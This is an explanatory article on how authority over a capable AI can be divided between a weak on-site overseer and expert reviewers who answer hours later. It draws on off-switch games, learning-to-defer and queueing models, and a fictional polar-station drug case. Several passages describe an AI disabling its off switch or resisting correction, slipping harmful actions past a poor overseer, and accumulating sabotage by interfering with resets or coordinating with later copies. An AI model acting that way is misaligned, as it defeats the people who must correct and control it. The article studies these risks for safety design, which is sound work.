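# Weak immediate oversight and strong delayed oversight of capable AI systems

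## The problem and its terms

Under weak immediate oversight and strong delayed oversight, two kinds of people supervise a capable AI system. A person on site can act at once but cannot tell whether the AI's reasoning is sound, while specialists elsewhere can tell but take hours or days to answer. This situation arises on ships, in remote clinics, on spacecraft, and in ordinary companies whose AI agents work overnight while the engineers sleep. The open question is how much authority to give the AI, the person on site, and the specialists.

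Suppose it is midwinter at an Antarctic station, and no aircraft can reach it for months. The crew has no doctor, so a technician with first-aid training looks after the sick, with the help of an AI medical assistant that reads the patient monitor and controls a locked drug cabinet and an infusion pump. Doctors at a hospital overseas take about six hours to answer the station's messages. One night the cook develops crushing chest pain. The assistant analyses his electrocardiogram, concludes that a clot is blocking a coronary artery, and proposes a drug that dissolves clots. If the diagnosis is right, more heart muscle dies with every hour of delay, and the cook may die too. But a tear in the wall of the aorta can cause very similar pain, and in that case the drug could kill him. Once the drug is in his blood, nobody can remove it.

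The case is fictional, but most of its parts exist. The review *Arctic & Antarctic dermatology* describes winter evacuation from polar stations as unreliable, and at the Indian station Maitri emergency air evacuation is impossible from March to November, according to *Reasons for medical consultation among members of the Indian Scientific Expeditions*. Maitri has its own doctors and an operating theatre, so the lack of a doctor in this case is less typical. It is normal in spaceflight, where a crew member with 40 hours of paramedic-level training serves as medical officer on missions without a physician, as *Corneal thermal burn injuries during long-duration spaceflight* explains. Remote medical advice also has a long history. *Telemedicine Services for the Arctic* describes an Antarctic programme that sent heart tracings to doctors by fax and e-mail and looked at the potential use of clot-dissolving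 drugs. Kelly (2025), in *How Google and NASA are testing AI for medical care in space*, described an AI assistant for crews who cannot reach a doctor on Earth. It was a proof of concept that Google and NASA had tested on medical scenarios, scored the way examiners score medical students.

### What each overseer lacks

The technician is the *on-site overseer* and the doctors are the *remote reviewer*. The delay between an action or question and the reviewer's answer is the *latency*. For a fast software agent, the number of decisions it makes during the delay is often a better measure of latency than elapsed time.

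In the summer of 2025 a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, brought together computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers to ask when human oversight of AI is effective. The seminar's organisers, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, list four conditions, which Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, had already defined:

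- *Epistemic access*: the overseer knows enough about the situation, including what the risk is and which action would reduce it.
- *Causal power*: the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work confers none.
- *Self-control*: the overseer can choose any available course of action and carry it through. Exhaustion and monotony wear this down.
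- *Fitting intentions*: the overseer wants to reduce the risk.

On this account an overseer is effective only with all four, each to a degree that suits the context.

The technician has ample causal power, since she can shut off the pump or refuse to connect it. Her epistemic access is limited. She can see that the cook is grey and sweating, but not whether the tracing shows a clot. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when there is evidence that it is wrong, makes this worse. Sterz and colleagues point out that the bias is most likely with a system that usually works well, because it is then rational to attend to something else. The technician's intentions are good, but her self-control is less certain when she is alone at three in the morning with a friend in pain.

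The doctors have the training, the intentions and the calm, but they cannot affect what happens in the next six hours. They also know less about the case than their qualifications suggest, because they are judging the patient as he was when the message left. He may since have grown worse, or developed a sign that rules the drug out, and only the technician can see that. The relevant knowledge is therefore divided between the doctors and the technician, and putting the doctors in charge does not bring all of it together.

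*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) describes both defects when it says that a human who "receives the wrong evidence or arrives after the consequential state change" is not a meaningful control. The EU's AI Act calls for overseers with competence, training and authority, and each of these people would lack something it requires. The definition does not settle whether the two together could make up one effective overseer. Sterz and colleagues allow several people to be responsible for the same risk, but only if each meets the conditions individually, and they leave group responsibility aside for simplicity. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that grew out of the seminar, goes further by treating oversight as something organisations often spread over several people and layers. An overseer who meets a risk she cannot handle may pass it to another layer,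 but that helps only if the situation remains stable until the other layer responds.

### Five powers and five ways to divide them

Authority over an AI's action consists of several powers, which different parties can hold. Someone *proposes* the action, and in the station this is nearly always the AI. Someone may *stop* the action, by halting or refusing it, without having to show that it is wrong. Someone may *release* an action that the system has withheld. Qualified people may *set rules in advance* through a standing order, which permits a named action under named conditions without a further request. An example is "give aspirin for a suspected heart attack unless the patient is allergic". Experts may *review afterwards* what the AI did, to correct the AI and its rules.

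Stopping and releasing require different knowledge. The technician needs only a doubt to stop the pump, but to release the clot drug responsibly, somebody needs grounds for thinking that the diagnosis is right. This is the reason to consider giving the two powers to different people, as in the last row below.

| Division of authority | What happens to the cook | Who can release the clot drug |
|---|---|---|
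| (a) The on-site overseer has the final say | The technician accepts or refuses the AI's proposal | The technician |
| (b) The AI waits for the remote reviewer | The drug stays locked until the doctors reply | The doctors |
| (c) The AI acts within standing orders | The AI gives whatever the doctors' written conditions allow | The doctors, in advance |
| (d) The AI acts freely and experts review it later | The AI starts the drug, and the doctors read the log afterwards | The AI |
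| (e) The on-site overseer may stop anything, but only the remote reviewer may release irreversible actions | Aspirin and monitoring start unless the technician objects, and the clot drug waits | The doctors |

Each division has a weak point. The technician's final say rests on a judgement she cannot make. Waiting means six more hours of damage to the heart muscle. Standing orders can fail in cases their writers did not foresee, and a patient whose symptoms fit the written conditions may still have a torn aorta. Later review comes too late to protect the cook, though it can protect the next patient. Reserving irreversible actions for the doctors brings back the delay where the stakes are highest, and it also requires someone to sort actions into reversible and irreversible. If the AI does the sorting, it determines which of its own actions the doctors see beforehand. *Concrete Problems in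 AI Safety* (2016), an early and influential agenda for the field, listed this as a challenge: human checks on risky actions work only if the agent is a good judge of which actions are risky.

### Timing, reversibility and the danger of stopping

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call oversight synchronous if the human can intervene before the output takes effect, however long that takes. The doctors' oversight is therefore not asynchronous just because they are slower than the technician. If they reply after six hours while the drug is still locked away, they are exercising synchronous oversight with latency. If the cook has already been given the drug by the time they read the log, their oversight is asynchronous and can change only later decisions. Standing orders belong to a separate category, anticipatory oversight, because they limit in advance what the AI may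 do.

Baum and Laux also distinguish a gate (a required approval, without which nothing happens) from a switch (a veto, where the process runs unless someone intervenes). Division (e) gives the doctors a gate for irreversible actions and the technician a switch for everything else. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, would call the doctors' hold on the drug "control" rather than "oversight", a term they keep mainly for review after the event and for governance. The disagreement is about words, but the distinction between control and later review is important. If an agent asks only after it has done something irreversible, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) classes the exchange as notification rather than control.

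An action is reversible if someone can restore the earlier situation before lasting harm follows. Switching on a monitor is reversible, unlike injecting a drug to dissolve a clot. Reversibility also depends on where the action happens, since an overdose that a hospital could counteract may be irreversible at a station without the antidote. Waiting can be irreversible too, because heart muscle that dies during a six-hour delay does not grow back.

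This is why the power to stop is riskier than it sounds. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) begins with the red button beside an escalator. The hazard is plain, anyone present has the authority to press the button, and doing so takes no expertise. Yet at a station near Boston in February 2026, riders passed a man caught in the steps for more than twenty minutes before an employee stopped the escalator. The man died ten days later. An unwarranted stop can also injure riders. The cook's case has none of the escalator's advantages, because the hazard is hidden and halting the treatment leaves the clot in place.

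The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to halt "in a safe state" when stopped, but Perez observes that such rules rarely specify what a safe state is. A working group at the Dagstuhl seminar met the same difficulty with self-driving cars. It imagined a remote overseer who answers calls from a whole fleet, left time-critical decisions to the vehicle, and asked whether the vehicle has a safe state at all. An untreated patient may have none. In such cases, the system can only take a *holding action*, a cautious step that keeps the situation tolerable while it waits for an answer. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* lists finding safe actions to take during such a wait as a separate challenge.

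Holding actions can also fail because people cannot sustain them for long enough. *Linking Disaster Risk Reduction and Healthcare in Locations with Limited Accessibility* recounts how a krait, a venomous snake, bit the lead scientist of a biology expedition in Burma in September 2001, almost 13 km from the nearest radio. Krait venom can paralyse for up to two days. His companions gave artificial respiration, and medical staff eventually arrived, but nobody could arrange an air evacuation or a proper respirator, and he died. Artificial respiration was a sensible holding action, but his companions could not keep it up for as long as the venom lasted.

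### Scalable oversight

These questions belong to the wider field of *scalable oversight*, which studies how weaker overseers can supervise more capable AI systems. The term originally referred to a shortage of time. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* described a cleaning robot whose owner could judge its work properly with a few hours of inspection, but could not do so for every training example and so relied on easily observed signals such as visible dirt. The paper suggested combining rare, thorough evaluations with frequent, imperfect ones. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) used the term for a shortage of ability, where the system may outperform its supervisors at most of the skills the task needs. The polar station has both shortages, since doctors are scarce and the technician is outmatched. In *An Approach to Technical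 AGI Safety and Security* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind expected careful human oversight to remain too expensive for every action and discussed cheaper AI judges, which will typically be weaker than the systems they judge. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, present both definitions and report no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production. They also argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human overseers long before the output exceeds what experts can understand. If so, latency will be a problem even where the reviewers are fully competent.

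### What the evidence can show

Under certain assumptions, formal models can show when waiting is worthwhile and when an overseer's consent is informative, but they cannot show that a real overseer, such as a frightened technician, satisfies those assumptions.

Experiments with weak judges supply some of what the models lack. In *sandwiching*, a design Bowman and colleagues adopted from an earlier proposal, the AI is more capable than the non-experts who supervise it but less capable than a group of experts. The non-experts work without expert help, and the experts judge the results only at the end. One example, similar to the station, is testing whether people with no clinical training can get reliable medical advice from a language model. Unlike at the station, though, the experts cannot delay an action, and no patient's condition worsens while they deliberate.

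Studies of remote medicine and spaceflight isolate the effect of distance and delay, often with no AI involved. In *Communication delay increases procedure time and instructor task load during simulated suturing*, Yeam, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned novices to stitch under remote instruction with either almost no delay or a four-second delay. The delayed group took longer and their instructors reported a heavier mental load, though the stitches were no worse. People can still hold a conversation with a four-second delay, but not with a six-hour one. Medical records from polar stations, ships and submarines, whose corpsmen treat crews without a doctor aboard, cover long isolation and real emergencies. However, those crews are selected for good health, and nobody randomly assigned them different divisions of authority. AI products now in use show which divisions of authority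 operators choose and how these go wrong, mostly with files and code at stake.

No study appears to have compared the five divisions in a setting with a capable AI, an on-site overseer who cannot judge it, and a qualified reviewer who answers hours later. The closest is probably *ASHABot* (Ramjee, Meena and colleagues, 2024), which describes a project in Rajasthan, India. Community health workers with three to four weeks of initial training asked a chatbot questions and got immediate answers drawn from material that doctors had curated. When the chatbot found no answer in that material, it forwarded the question to several nurse-midwives with 18 months of training and later sent back their consensus. Twenty health workers and 15 nurse-midwives used it for two months.

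The forwarding rule misses errors that the chatbot doesn't recognise as doubtful. In an earlier pilot with test users, 75 of 374 answers were "I don't know" and 9 were inaccurate. The rule would send the 75 to a human but not the 9. This is the general weakness of *deferral*, in which an AI passes a decision to a human instead of acting on its own answer. The health workers, meanwhile, came to treat the chatbot as an authority.

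An earlier system for eye-surgery patients, *CataractBot* (2024), avoided this gap by giving each patient an immediate answer and having an expert verify it later. *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment* (2024) reports that experts in a larger deployment corrected 18.06% of the answers, and that about three quarters of these corrections added information. The developers had chosen cataract surgery because the stakes were low, and a late correction could usually still help. Neither chatbot could give a drug, and neither project compared different divisions of authority.

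## Calculating when to wait for the qualified reviewer

The simplest case is a single decision that an AI can either carry out at once or hold until the remote reviewer answers. The reviewer is less likely to make an error than the AI, but the delay causes harm of its own. Waiting is therefore better when the expected harm from the AI's error is greater than the harm from the delay plus the expected harm from the reviewer's error.

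Suppose the AI errs 5% of the time and the reviewer errs 1% of the time. Each error causes a loss of 100 units, and each hour of delay causes a loss of 0.5. Acting at once has an expected loss of 5. Waiting six hours has an expected loss of 4, with 3 from the delay and 1 from the reviewer's errors, so the AI should wait. Waiting twelve hours has an expected loss of 7, so the AI should act at once. The break-even point is eight hours, which is the difference between the two error rates, times the loss per error, divided by the loss per hour of delay.

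A more reliable AI has less reason to wait. If it is right 98% of the time, the break-even wait falls to two hours, and at 99% it matches the reviewer and should never wait. Higher stakes justify a longer wait. If an error costs 1,000, the break-even rises from the original eight hours to 80.

The AI's error rate is also the hardest of these numbers to know. With a six-hour wait, asking is worthwhile only if the AI's chance of error is above 4%, so changing the estimate by one percentage point can reverse the decision. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents built on four language models estimated their own reliability in tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Accurate confidence at each step also does not guarantee accurate confidence about the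 whole task. Ten steps that are each 95% reliable would all succeed about 60% of the time if their errors were independent, but errors within a task are linked, so the true figure may be quite different.

Computer scientists study this choice under the name *learning to defer*. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard version, in which a system either answers a case itself or passes it to an expert. If it answers, it loses one point for a wrong answer. If it defers, it takes a fixed penalty for asking and also loses one point if the expert is wrong. In the example above, a six-hour delay amounts to a penalty of 0.03, because the loss from the delay is 3 units and the loss from an error is 100. Most of this literature sets the penalty to zero, which leaves out the loss from delay. The off-switch game, a formal model of whether an AI should let a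 human switch it off, uses a similar comparison between acting and deferring.

Pugnana and colleagues also show that handing over the whole decision can waste information. In their example, a case has two features, each either 0 or 1, and the correct answer depends on both. The machine sees only the first feature and the expert only the second, so each is right half the time. No rule for choosing between them is right more than half the time, but a system that gets the missing feature from the expert and combines the two is always right. The doctors and the technician at the polar station also know different things. An AI that asks the technician what she sees, and sends her answer to the doctors with the cook's tracing, may gain more than one that only asks the doctors for a verdict.

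### Holding actions and irreversible actions

A holding action reduces the loss from waiting. Suppose that aspirin and monitoring cut the loss from delay from 0.5 to 0.2 an hour, but carry a small risk of their own that adds a loss of 1. A twelve-hour wait then loses 2.4 from the delay, 1 from the holding action and 1 from the reviewer's errors. The total falls from 7 to 4.4, and the break-even wait rises from eight hours to fifteen.

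This assumes that the holding action keeps working. If it fails after five hours and each further hour adds a loss of 3, a six-hour wait leads to a total loss of 6, which is worse than acting at once. The expedition in Burma faced this problem with artificial respiration. If the holding action can run out, the AI needs to know how often replies come late, because the average delay is enough only when every hour of waiting adds the same loss.

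Whether an action can be reversed matters even more. Suppose the reviewer can undo a wrong action six hours later, and the action causes a loss of 10 units before then. The AI can then act and ask at the same time. Its own errors cause an average loss of 0.5 units, and the reviewer's errors add about 1. The total of about 1.5 is well below the 4 units lost by waiting. If the action is irreversible, the reviewer's reply comes too late to help, and the average loss from acting first is 5 units again.

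Economists worked out the theory behind this for land development. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, introduced what is now called option value or quasi-option value. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates their model with two periods. An owner can develop a piece of land now or later, and development is permanent. The owner learns only at the start of the second period whether the land is worth more developed or preserved. An owner who waits can then choose the better use, while one who decides now must compare the average value of each use. The option value is the difference between the values these two owners can expect. It is never negative, and it does not depend on the owner disliking risk.

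In the AI's case, deciding now means a loss of 5 units and deciding after the reply means a loss of 1, so waiting is worth 4 units before subtracting the loss from delay. Waiting breaks even at eight hours, when the delay has used up those 4 units.

Fisher stresses that postponing a decision has value only because the decision maker learns something by waiting. If the reviewer will have no better information than the AI, or cannot interpret it, waiting has no value. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, add that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. That assumption fits a doctor's reply, but it fits less well when only the treatment itself would reveal whether the diagnosis was right.

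Waiting can also do permanent damage. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a handbook on cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of climate policy, where money spent on reducing emissions may be unrecoverable but so is the warming that occurs during a delay. The calculation has to count both losses, as it does for the cook, so irreversibility alone is not a reason to wait. The chapter also describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which option value mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary costs and benefits right. The same may well be true of an AI whose error rate nobody has measured.

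### Many decisions before the first correction

An AI that makes hundreds of decisions a day cannot wait for a reply to each. It may instead act freely while experts review its work and correct it later, as in division (d) at the polar station. The main concern is then how much harm it can do before the correction takes effect.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave a formal treatment of this in 2021. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, later used it in a proposed safety argument for AI systems that do research inside an AI company. Christiano calls a situation *low-stakes* if no small number of decisions matters much, so that only the average quality of the AI's behaviour is important. His definition uses three quantities:

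- ρ (rho) is the largest loss that any single decision can cause, compared with the best alternative.
- k is the latency, counted in decisions, before the developers have retrained the AI on what it did.
- T is the total number of decisions.

The exposure, ρk, is the most damage the AI can do before anyone corrects it. Suppose the AI makes 200 decisions a day, review and retraining take three days, and each decision can do at most one unit of damage. Then k is 600 and the exposure is 600 units. If 5% of the decisions are wrong and the errors are unrelated, the expected damage is 30 units. A fault that affects every decision in the same way, such as a bad software update, could cause damage much closer to 600 units.

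Latency here lasts until the AI's behaviour changes. If the experts find a fault on the third day but the developers take another week to fix it, k is 2,000.

Christiano aims to keep the total loss, compared with a well-aligned AI, to at most the order of ρk√T. Because this bound grows with the square root of the number of decisions, T, the average loss per decision shrinks towards zero, though it may do so slowly. Ignoring the formula's unknown constant, the bound is lower than the worst possible total only when T is greater than k². With a latency of 600 decisions, that takes 360,000 decisions, or almost five years. With a three-hour review, k is 25 and it takes 625 decisions, or about three days.

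How much harm latency does depends on how the cases arise. According to earlier results summarised in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (2013), delayed feedback multiplies the bound on a learning algorithm's loss when an adversary may choose the cases, but only adds to the bound when the cases come at random from a stable source. An AI that meets the same kinds of cases every week can therefore tolerate slow review better than one whose environment changes or whose users try to mislead it.

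All of this depends on the quality of the correction. Christiano assumed a good objective, meaning that the training signal correctly measures how good each decision was. He chose the low-stakes setting partly to isolate the problem of finding such an objective. He acknowledged that the mathematical guarantee holds for a simpler class of learning problems than those involving neural networks, and he relied on informal arguments to extend it.

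Buhl and colleagues add a term for an imperfect training signal, ρε′T, where ε′ is the share of cases in which the AI still errs even when training works as intended. This term grows in proportion to the number of decisions. With a 1% error rate, the AI loses up to 200 units in its first 20,000 decisions and up to another 200 in the next 20,000. Faster review does not reduce this loss, because the AI is learning the reviewers' own mistakes.

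Christiano also warned that low stakes in each decision do not make a situation safe. He imagined a world with so many safeguards that any large change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. If people there did not understand what an AI was doing, it could still cause enormous trouble through many steps that each looked harmless, and a reviewer who judged decisions one at a time might approve all of them.

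Buhl and colleagues try to limit this kind of accumulation. In their design, an AI agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection for a fixed period, such as twelve hours, and sends out a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. The safety argument requires that serious sabotage would take more bad actions than the agent's error rate allows in one period. They assume every error has the worst possible result, since they have no good way to tell where the training signal fails or what the resulting errors would do. The reset is the weak point, because errors can accumulate from one period to the next if the agent can interfere with it or coordinate with later copies of itself. They judge the argument is not strong with current techniques.

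It also fails by definition when a few decisions, such as the one about the clot drug, can do unacceptable harm. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies such cases with an agent that can consult a mentor. The paper proves that, in general, any algorithm either asks the mentor constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's way of deciding is regular enough for an algorithm to learn, the agent can ask less and less often while its performance approaches the mentor's.

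*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended this to agents that must do their job well in addition to avoiding disaster. The agent compares its current situation with those the mentor has already advised it on. If the situation is too unfamiliar, it asks, and otherwise it mostly follows what it has learned. This may not reduce the number of questions by much. If situations differ along ten dimensions, the formula gives roughly 530,000 questions for a million decisions, ignoring constant factors. The method also needs a perfect measure of how similar two situations are, and no such measure exists.

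For a remote reviewer, the more serious limitation is that the mentor always answers before the agent acts. The examples are a doctor overseeing an AI surgeon and a backup driver in an autonomous car, who are both present when the agent needs an answer. The guarantee does not cover what the agent should do during six hours of silence. It could apply there only if the agent had a holding action that was safe for that long.

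### When the questions form a queue

So far we have assumed that the reviewer's delay is fixed. In most organisations it depends on how many questions the AI asks, since each question lengthens the wait for the others. For example, the wait would grow if many driverless taxis called the same remote staff at once.

In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) built what they believe is the first model of learning to defer with such a queue. They had social media in mind. Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in 2023, or four million posts a month for each reviewer. Their algorithm sends a post to a human when the expected harm from relying on the AI's judgement exceeds the estimated harm from making other posts wait. A fixed confidence threshold cannot do this, because it sends the same kinds of posts however busy the reviewers are.

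*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, October 2026) applied a similar idea to language models. In each round a question arrives, and the language model gives an answer and a confidence level. The system then either releases the answer or queues the question for an expert. In the main experiments, the system incurred a holding cost of 0.03 per round for each question in the queue, a fee of 0.25 for each expert review, and a cost of 1 for each wrong answer it released. The expert had a 35% chance of finishing a question in each round, and the queue could hold eight questions.

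The best policy is to defer when the expected cost of a wrong answer exceeds the *marginal cost* of deferral, which includes the fee and the extra waiting that one more question causes, for itself and for later questions. The marginal cost rises with the backlog, so the system should ask about fewer answers as the queue fills. With the costs above, it should never ask about an answer that is more than about 69% likely to be right, even when the queue is empty. That cut-off would be absurdly low for a clot drug. It follows from a review fee that is a quarter of the cost of an error, and a much higher cost of error would raise it.

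The experts' speed affects the system's accuracy. In a separate simulation with an error cost of 2, Saketos and colleagues varied the expert's chance of finishing a question in each round from 20% to 100%. The share of correct answers rose from 77% to 99%, because quicker experts made it worthwhile for the system to ask more often. When the researchers instead raised the fee for a review from 0.25 to 3, the system stopped asking and got 68% right, which is the language model's accuracy on its own.

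A system of this kind also has to learn how reliable its answers are from feedback that is *selective*, because only the questions that reach an expert get checked, and *delayed*, because each result arrives after the wait in the queue. Suppose answers at a certain confidence level are right 60% of the time, so the system ought to refer them. There is about a 22% chance that the first three the expert checks are all correct. A system that relies on this record will estimate that such answers are right 100% of the time and stop referring them. Since nobody checks the answers it releases, it never gets the feedback that would correct this estimate.

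Saketos and colleagues avoid the trap with an algorithm, KL-PBD, that uses a deliberately low estimate of the model's accuracy that is still consistent with the evidence. The estimate starts at zero, so the algorithm requests reviews often at first, and it relies on the model only after enough reviews have come back. They tested it on small Qwen language models with questions from two mathematics collections, GSM8K and NuminaMath, and a medical one, MedMCQA, using 100,000 questions per run. The table gives the average extra loss over 100 runs, compared with the best policy for someone who already knew the model's accuracy. One unit is the loss from one wrong answer.

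| Rule for asking the expert | Medical questions (Qwen3-4B) | GSM8K mathematics (Qwen3-0.6B) |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic estimate (KL-PBD) | 100 | 288 |
| Less cautious version of it (KL-PBD+) | 40 | 94 |
| Observed average, without pessimism | 2,237 | 1,468 |
| Model's confidence taken at face value | 2,579 | 146 |
| Learns accuracy but ignores the queue | 7,611 | 4,655 |

The confidence level in these tests was the share of 20 attempts at a question that gave the same answer. On the mathematics questions in the table, it predicted accuracy well, and taking it at face value worked better than the more cautious of the two pessimistic rules. On the medical questions, it was almost useless. Even when all 20 attempts agreed, the larger model was right only 79% of the time.

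The trap appeared clearly in the runs that used the observed average. With another small model on NuminaMath, the same rule on the same data produced an extra cost of 11 in one run and 10,658 in another, depending largely on early luck. Runs with fewer referrals to the experts did worse, so an operator who looked only at the number of referrals might have mistaken the bad runs for efficient ones.

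Lykouris and Weng's algorithm instead sends some posts to reviewers mainly to obtain the label, even when the post itself would not justify the delay. These posts go to the front of the line, but only one may wait at a time, so that they do not take up too much of the reviewers' time. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues designed an agent that likewise asks about a random selection of familiar situations. ASHABot, the health workers' chatbot in Rajasthan, had no such check in its forwarding rule.

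Saketos and colleagues assume that the experts are always right, so every review teaches the correct answer. This exaggerates the value of asking. In the single decision at the start, the break-even wait falls from ten hours to eight if the reviewer errs 1% of the time, and to four if the error rate is 3%. Reviewers with a long queue may also become less careful, in which case a backlog would make their answers worse as well as later.

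The model also treats every wrong answer as equally harmful, and it has no holding action for when the queue is full. Instead, the system releases the language model's answer, however unreliable it is. That may be acceptable for mathematics problems, but at the polar station the AI would give the clot drug because the doctors were busy. For irreversible actions, the system would have to respond to a full queue by keeping the drug locked and continuing the cook's aspirin and monitoring. The doctors would need enough spare capacity to answer before those measures stopped being enough.

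## Formal models of an overseer who cannot follow the reasoning

The waiting calculations rely on the reviewer making fewer errors than the AI. The on-site overseer may make more errors than the AI, but she is the only person who can stop it in time. It therefore matters whether her veto helps even if she judges the AI's proposals poorly.

### What a poor veto is worth

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models oversight as a game between a human and an AI. The AI is considering an action whose value to the human is U. It can act at once, which yields U, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the AI off. The AI's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is unsure what U is.

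If the human is rational, she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting is then never worse than the AI's other options, and it is strictly better whenever the AI thinks U could be either positive or negative. The AI therefore has a reason to leave its off switch working, even if it is fairly confident that the action is good.

The result changes if the human makes errors. Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. The table shows the average value of four arrangements, and then of the same arrangements with a better AI.

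| Arrangement | 80% of actions are good | 98% of actions are good |
|---|---|---|
| The AI acts without asking | 4 | 9.4 |
| Perfect veto | 8 | 9.8 |
| Poor veto (passes 90% of good actions and 40% of bad ones) | 5.6 | 8.66 |
| Random veto (passes half of all actions) | 2 | 4.7 |

With the first AI, the overseer's poor veto adds 1.6, even though she lets through two in five harmful actions. With the better AI, the same veto does more harm than good, because she has fewer harmful actions to catch and more good ones to block. Her veto breaks even when about 92% of the AI's actions are good.

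An overseer with strong automation bias might approve every good action and 95% of the bad ones. Her veto raises the first AI's average from 4 to only 4.2, but it does not lower the better AI's average. By this measure, refusing at random is much worse than approving almost everything.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived a general formula for an AI whose belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the AI's next best option is

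Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action of value U, and π′(U) is how fast that probability rises as U increases. C is the event that the human overrules the AI's best guess. The first term is large when the AI is uncertain and the human's decisions track the real value of the action. The second is the AI's expected loss if lightning strikes, instead of a human, switched it off equally often. The paper's example of a negative Δ is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the toddler an off switch, because its task is clear and the toddler cannot judge its driving.

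Their error-prone human is more reassuring than the technician, though, because she makes mistakes mainly when little is at stake. For example, when β = 5 in the formula for her errors, she has a 45% chance of allowing an action that does 1 unit of harm, but only a 2% chance of allowing one that does 20 units. A technician who cannot read a heart tracing is no less likely to make a mistake when the drug is more dangerous.

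### When the AI's estimates are wrong

The case for removing the poor veto depends on the AI really being 98% accurate. Suppose the AI puts its accuracy at 98% when it is really 80%. Removing the veto would then gain 0.74 by the AI's estimate but actually lose 1.6. An operator who cannot tell whether the AI is 98% or 80% accurate should keep the veto unless the chance that it is 98% accurate exceeds about 68%.

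If the AI pursues goals its designers did not intend, the veto can help much more. Suppose half of its actions are harmful as a result. The average is then −5 if the AI acts without asking, and the same poor veto raises it to +0.5. But this assumes that the AI does not deliberately choose harmful actions that the overseer is likely to miss. If she misses all of them and still blocks a tenth of the good actions, the average is −5.5, slightly worse than with no veto.

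In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) compared a robot that follows every order with one that infers what the human wants from the orders and acts on that. When the human is imperfect and the robot's model of her is correct, the best robot of the second kind always does better than a blindly obedient one. When the model left out things the human cared about, the robot disobeyed more than it should, and obedience could be the better policy. Adding irrelevant features to the model made the robot more obedient, but it still did better than a blindly obedient one. Milli and colleagues concluded that designers should err on the side of obedience while such models are imperfect.

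An AI's own calculation is therefore a poor basis for deciding whether it should remain under a veto. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that with an error-prone human, the AI keeps its off switch only if it is uncertain. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise finds that a very certain AI has less reason to defer to a human it knows to be irrational. *The Veto Variable* (2026) adds that an AI that can get the same information elsewhere may do better to disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide, a problem Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had acknowledged. The paper also cites Carey's result that an AI with wrong assumptions about the human's values or rationality can resist correction even within this framework. Because the overconfident AI that most needs a veto has the least reason to accept one, the power to stop it has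 to work whether or not it agrees.

### When the human and the AI see different things

In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything that matters. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its main example, a human wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy or modern. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code yields a payoff of 0.

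| Version, which only the human sees | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the human's best response is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the AI instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to 1.75, close to the 2 they would get by pooling all their information. So even an AI that has exactly the same goals as a perfectly rational human should sometimes act without asking her.

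Garber and colleagues prove that a party who has all the relevant information the other has can make the decision alone. At the polar station, the technician, the AI and the doctors each know something the others don't, so none of them is in that position.

Giving the human more information can make the AI ask her less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, if the human sees only the first digit of the version number, the AI should always ask before running code. If she sees the full number, it should ask about one type of code and run the other without asking. The average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33, but the human has a say in fewer cases. Letting the AI send her a limited number of messages can also make it ask less often. A designer may therefore have to trade off good results against human control.

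If the AI can pass on everything it has observed, the human can always decide. This is the least realistic part of the theory for a weak overseer, because it assumes that anyone who receives information understands it. The technician could not read the tracing even if she were shown all of it. Garber and colleagues also assume that asking the human has no drawbacks and that the game lasts one round, so nobody's condition can worsen while the human thinks.

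### The Oversight Game

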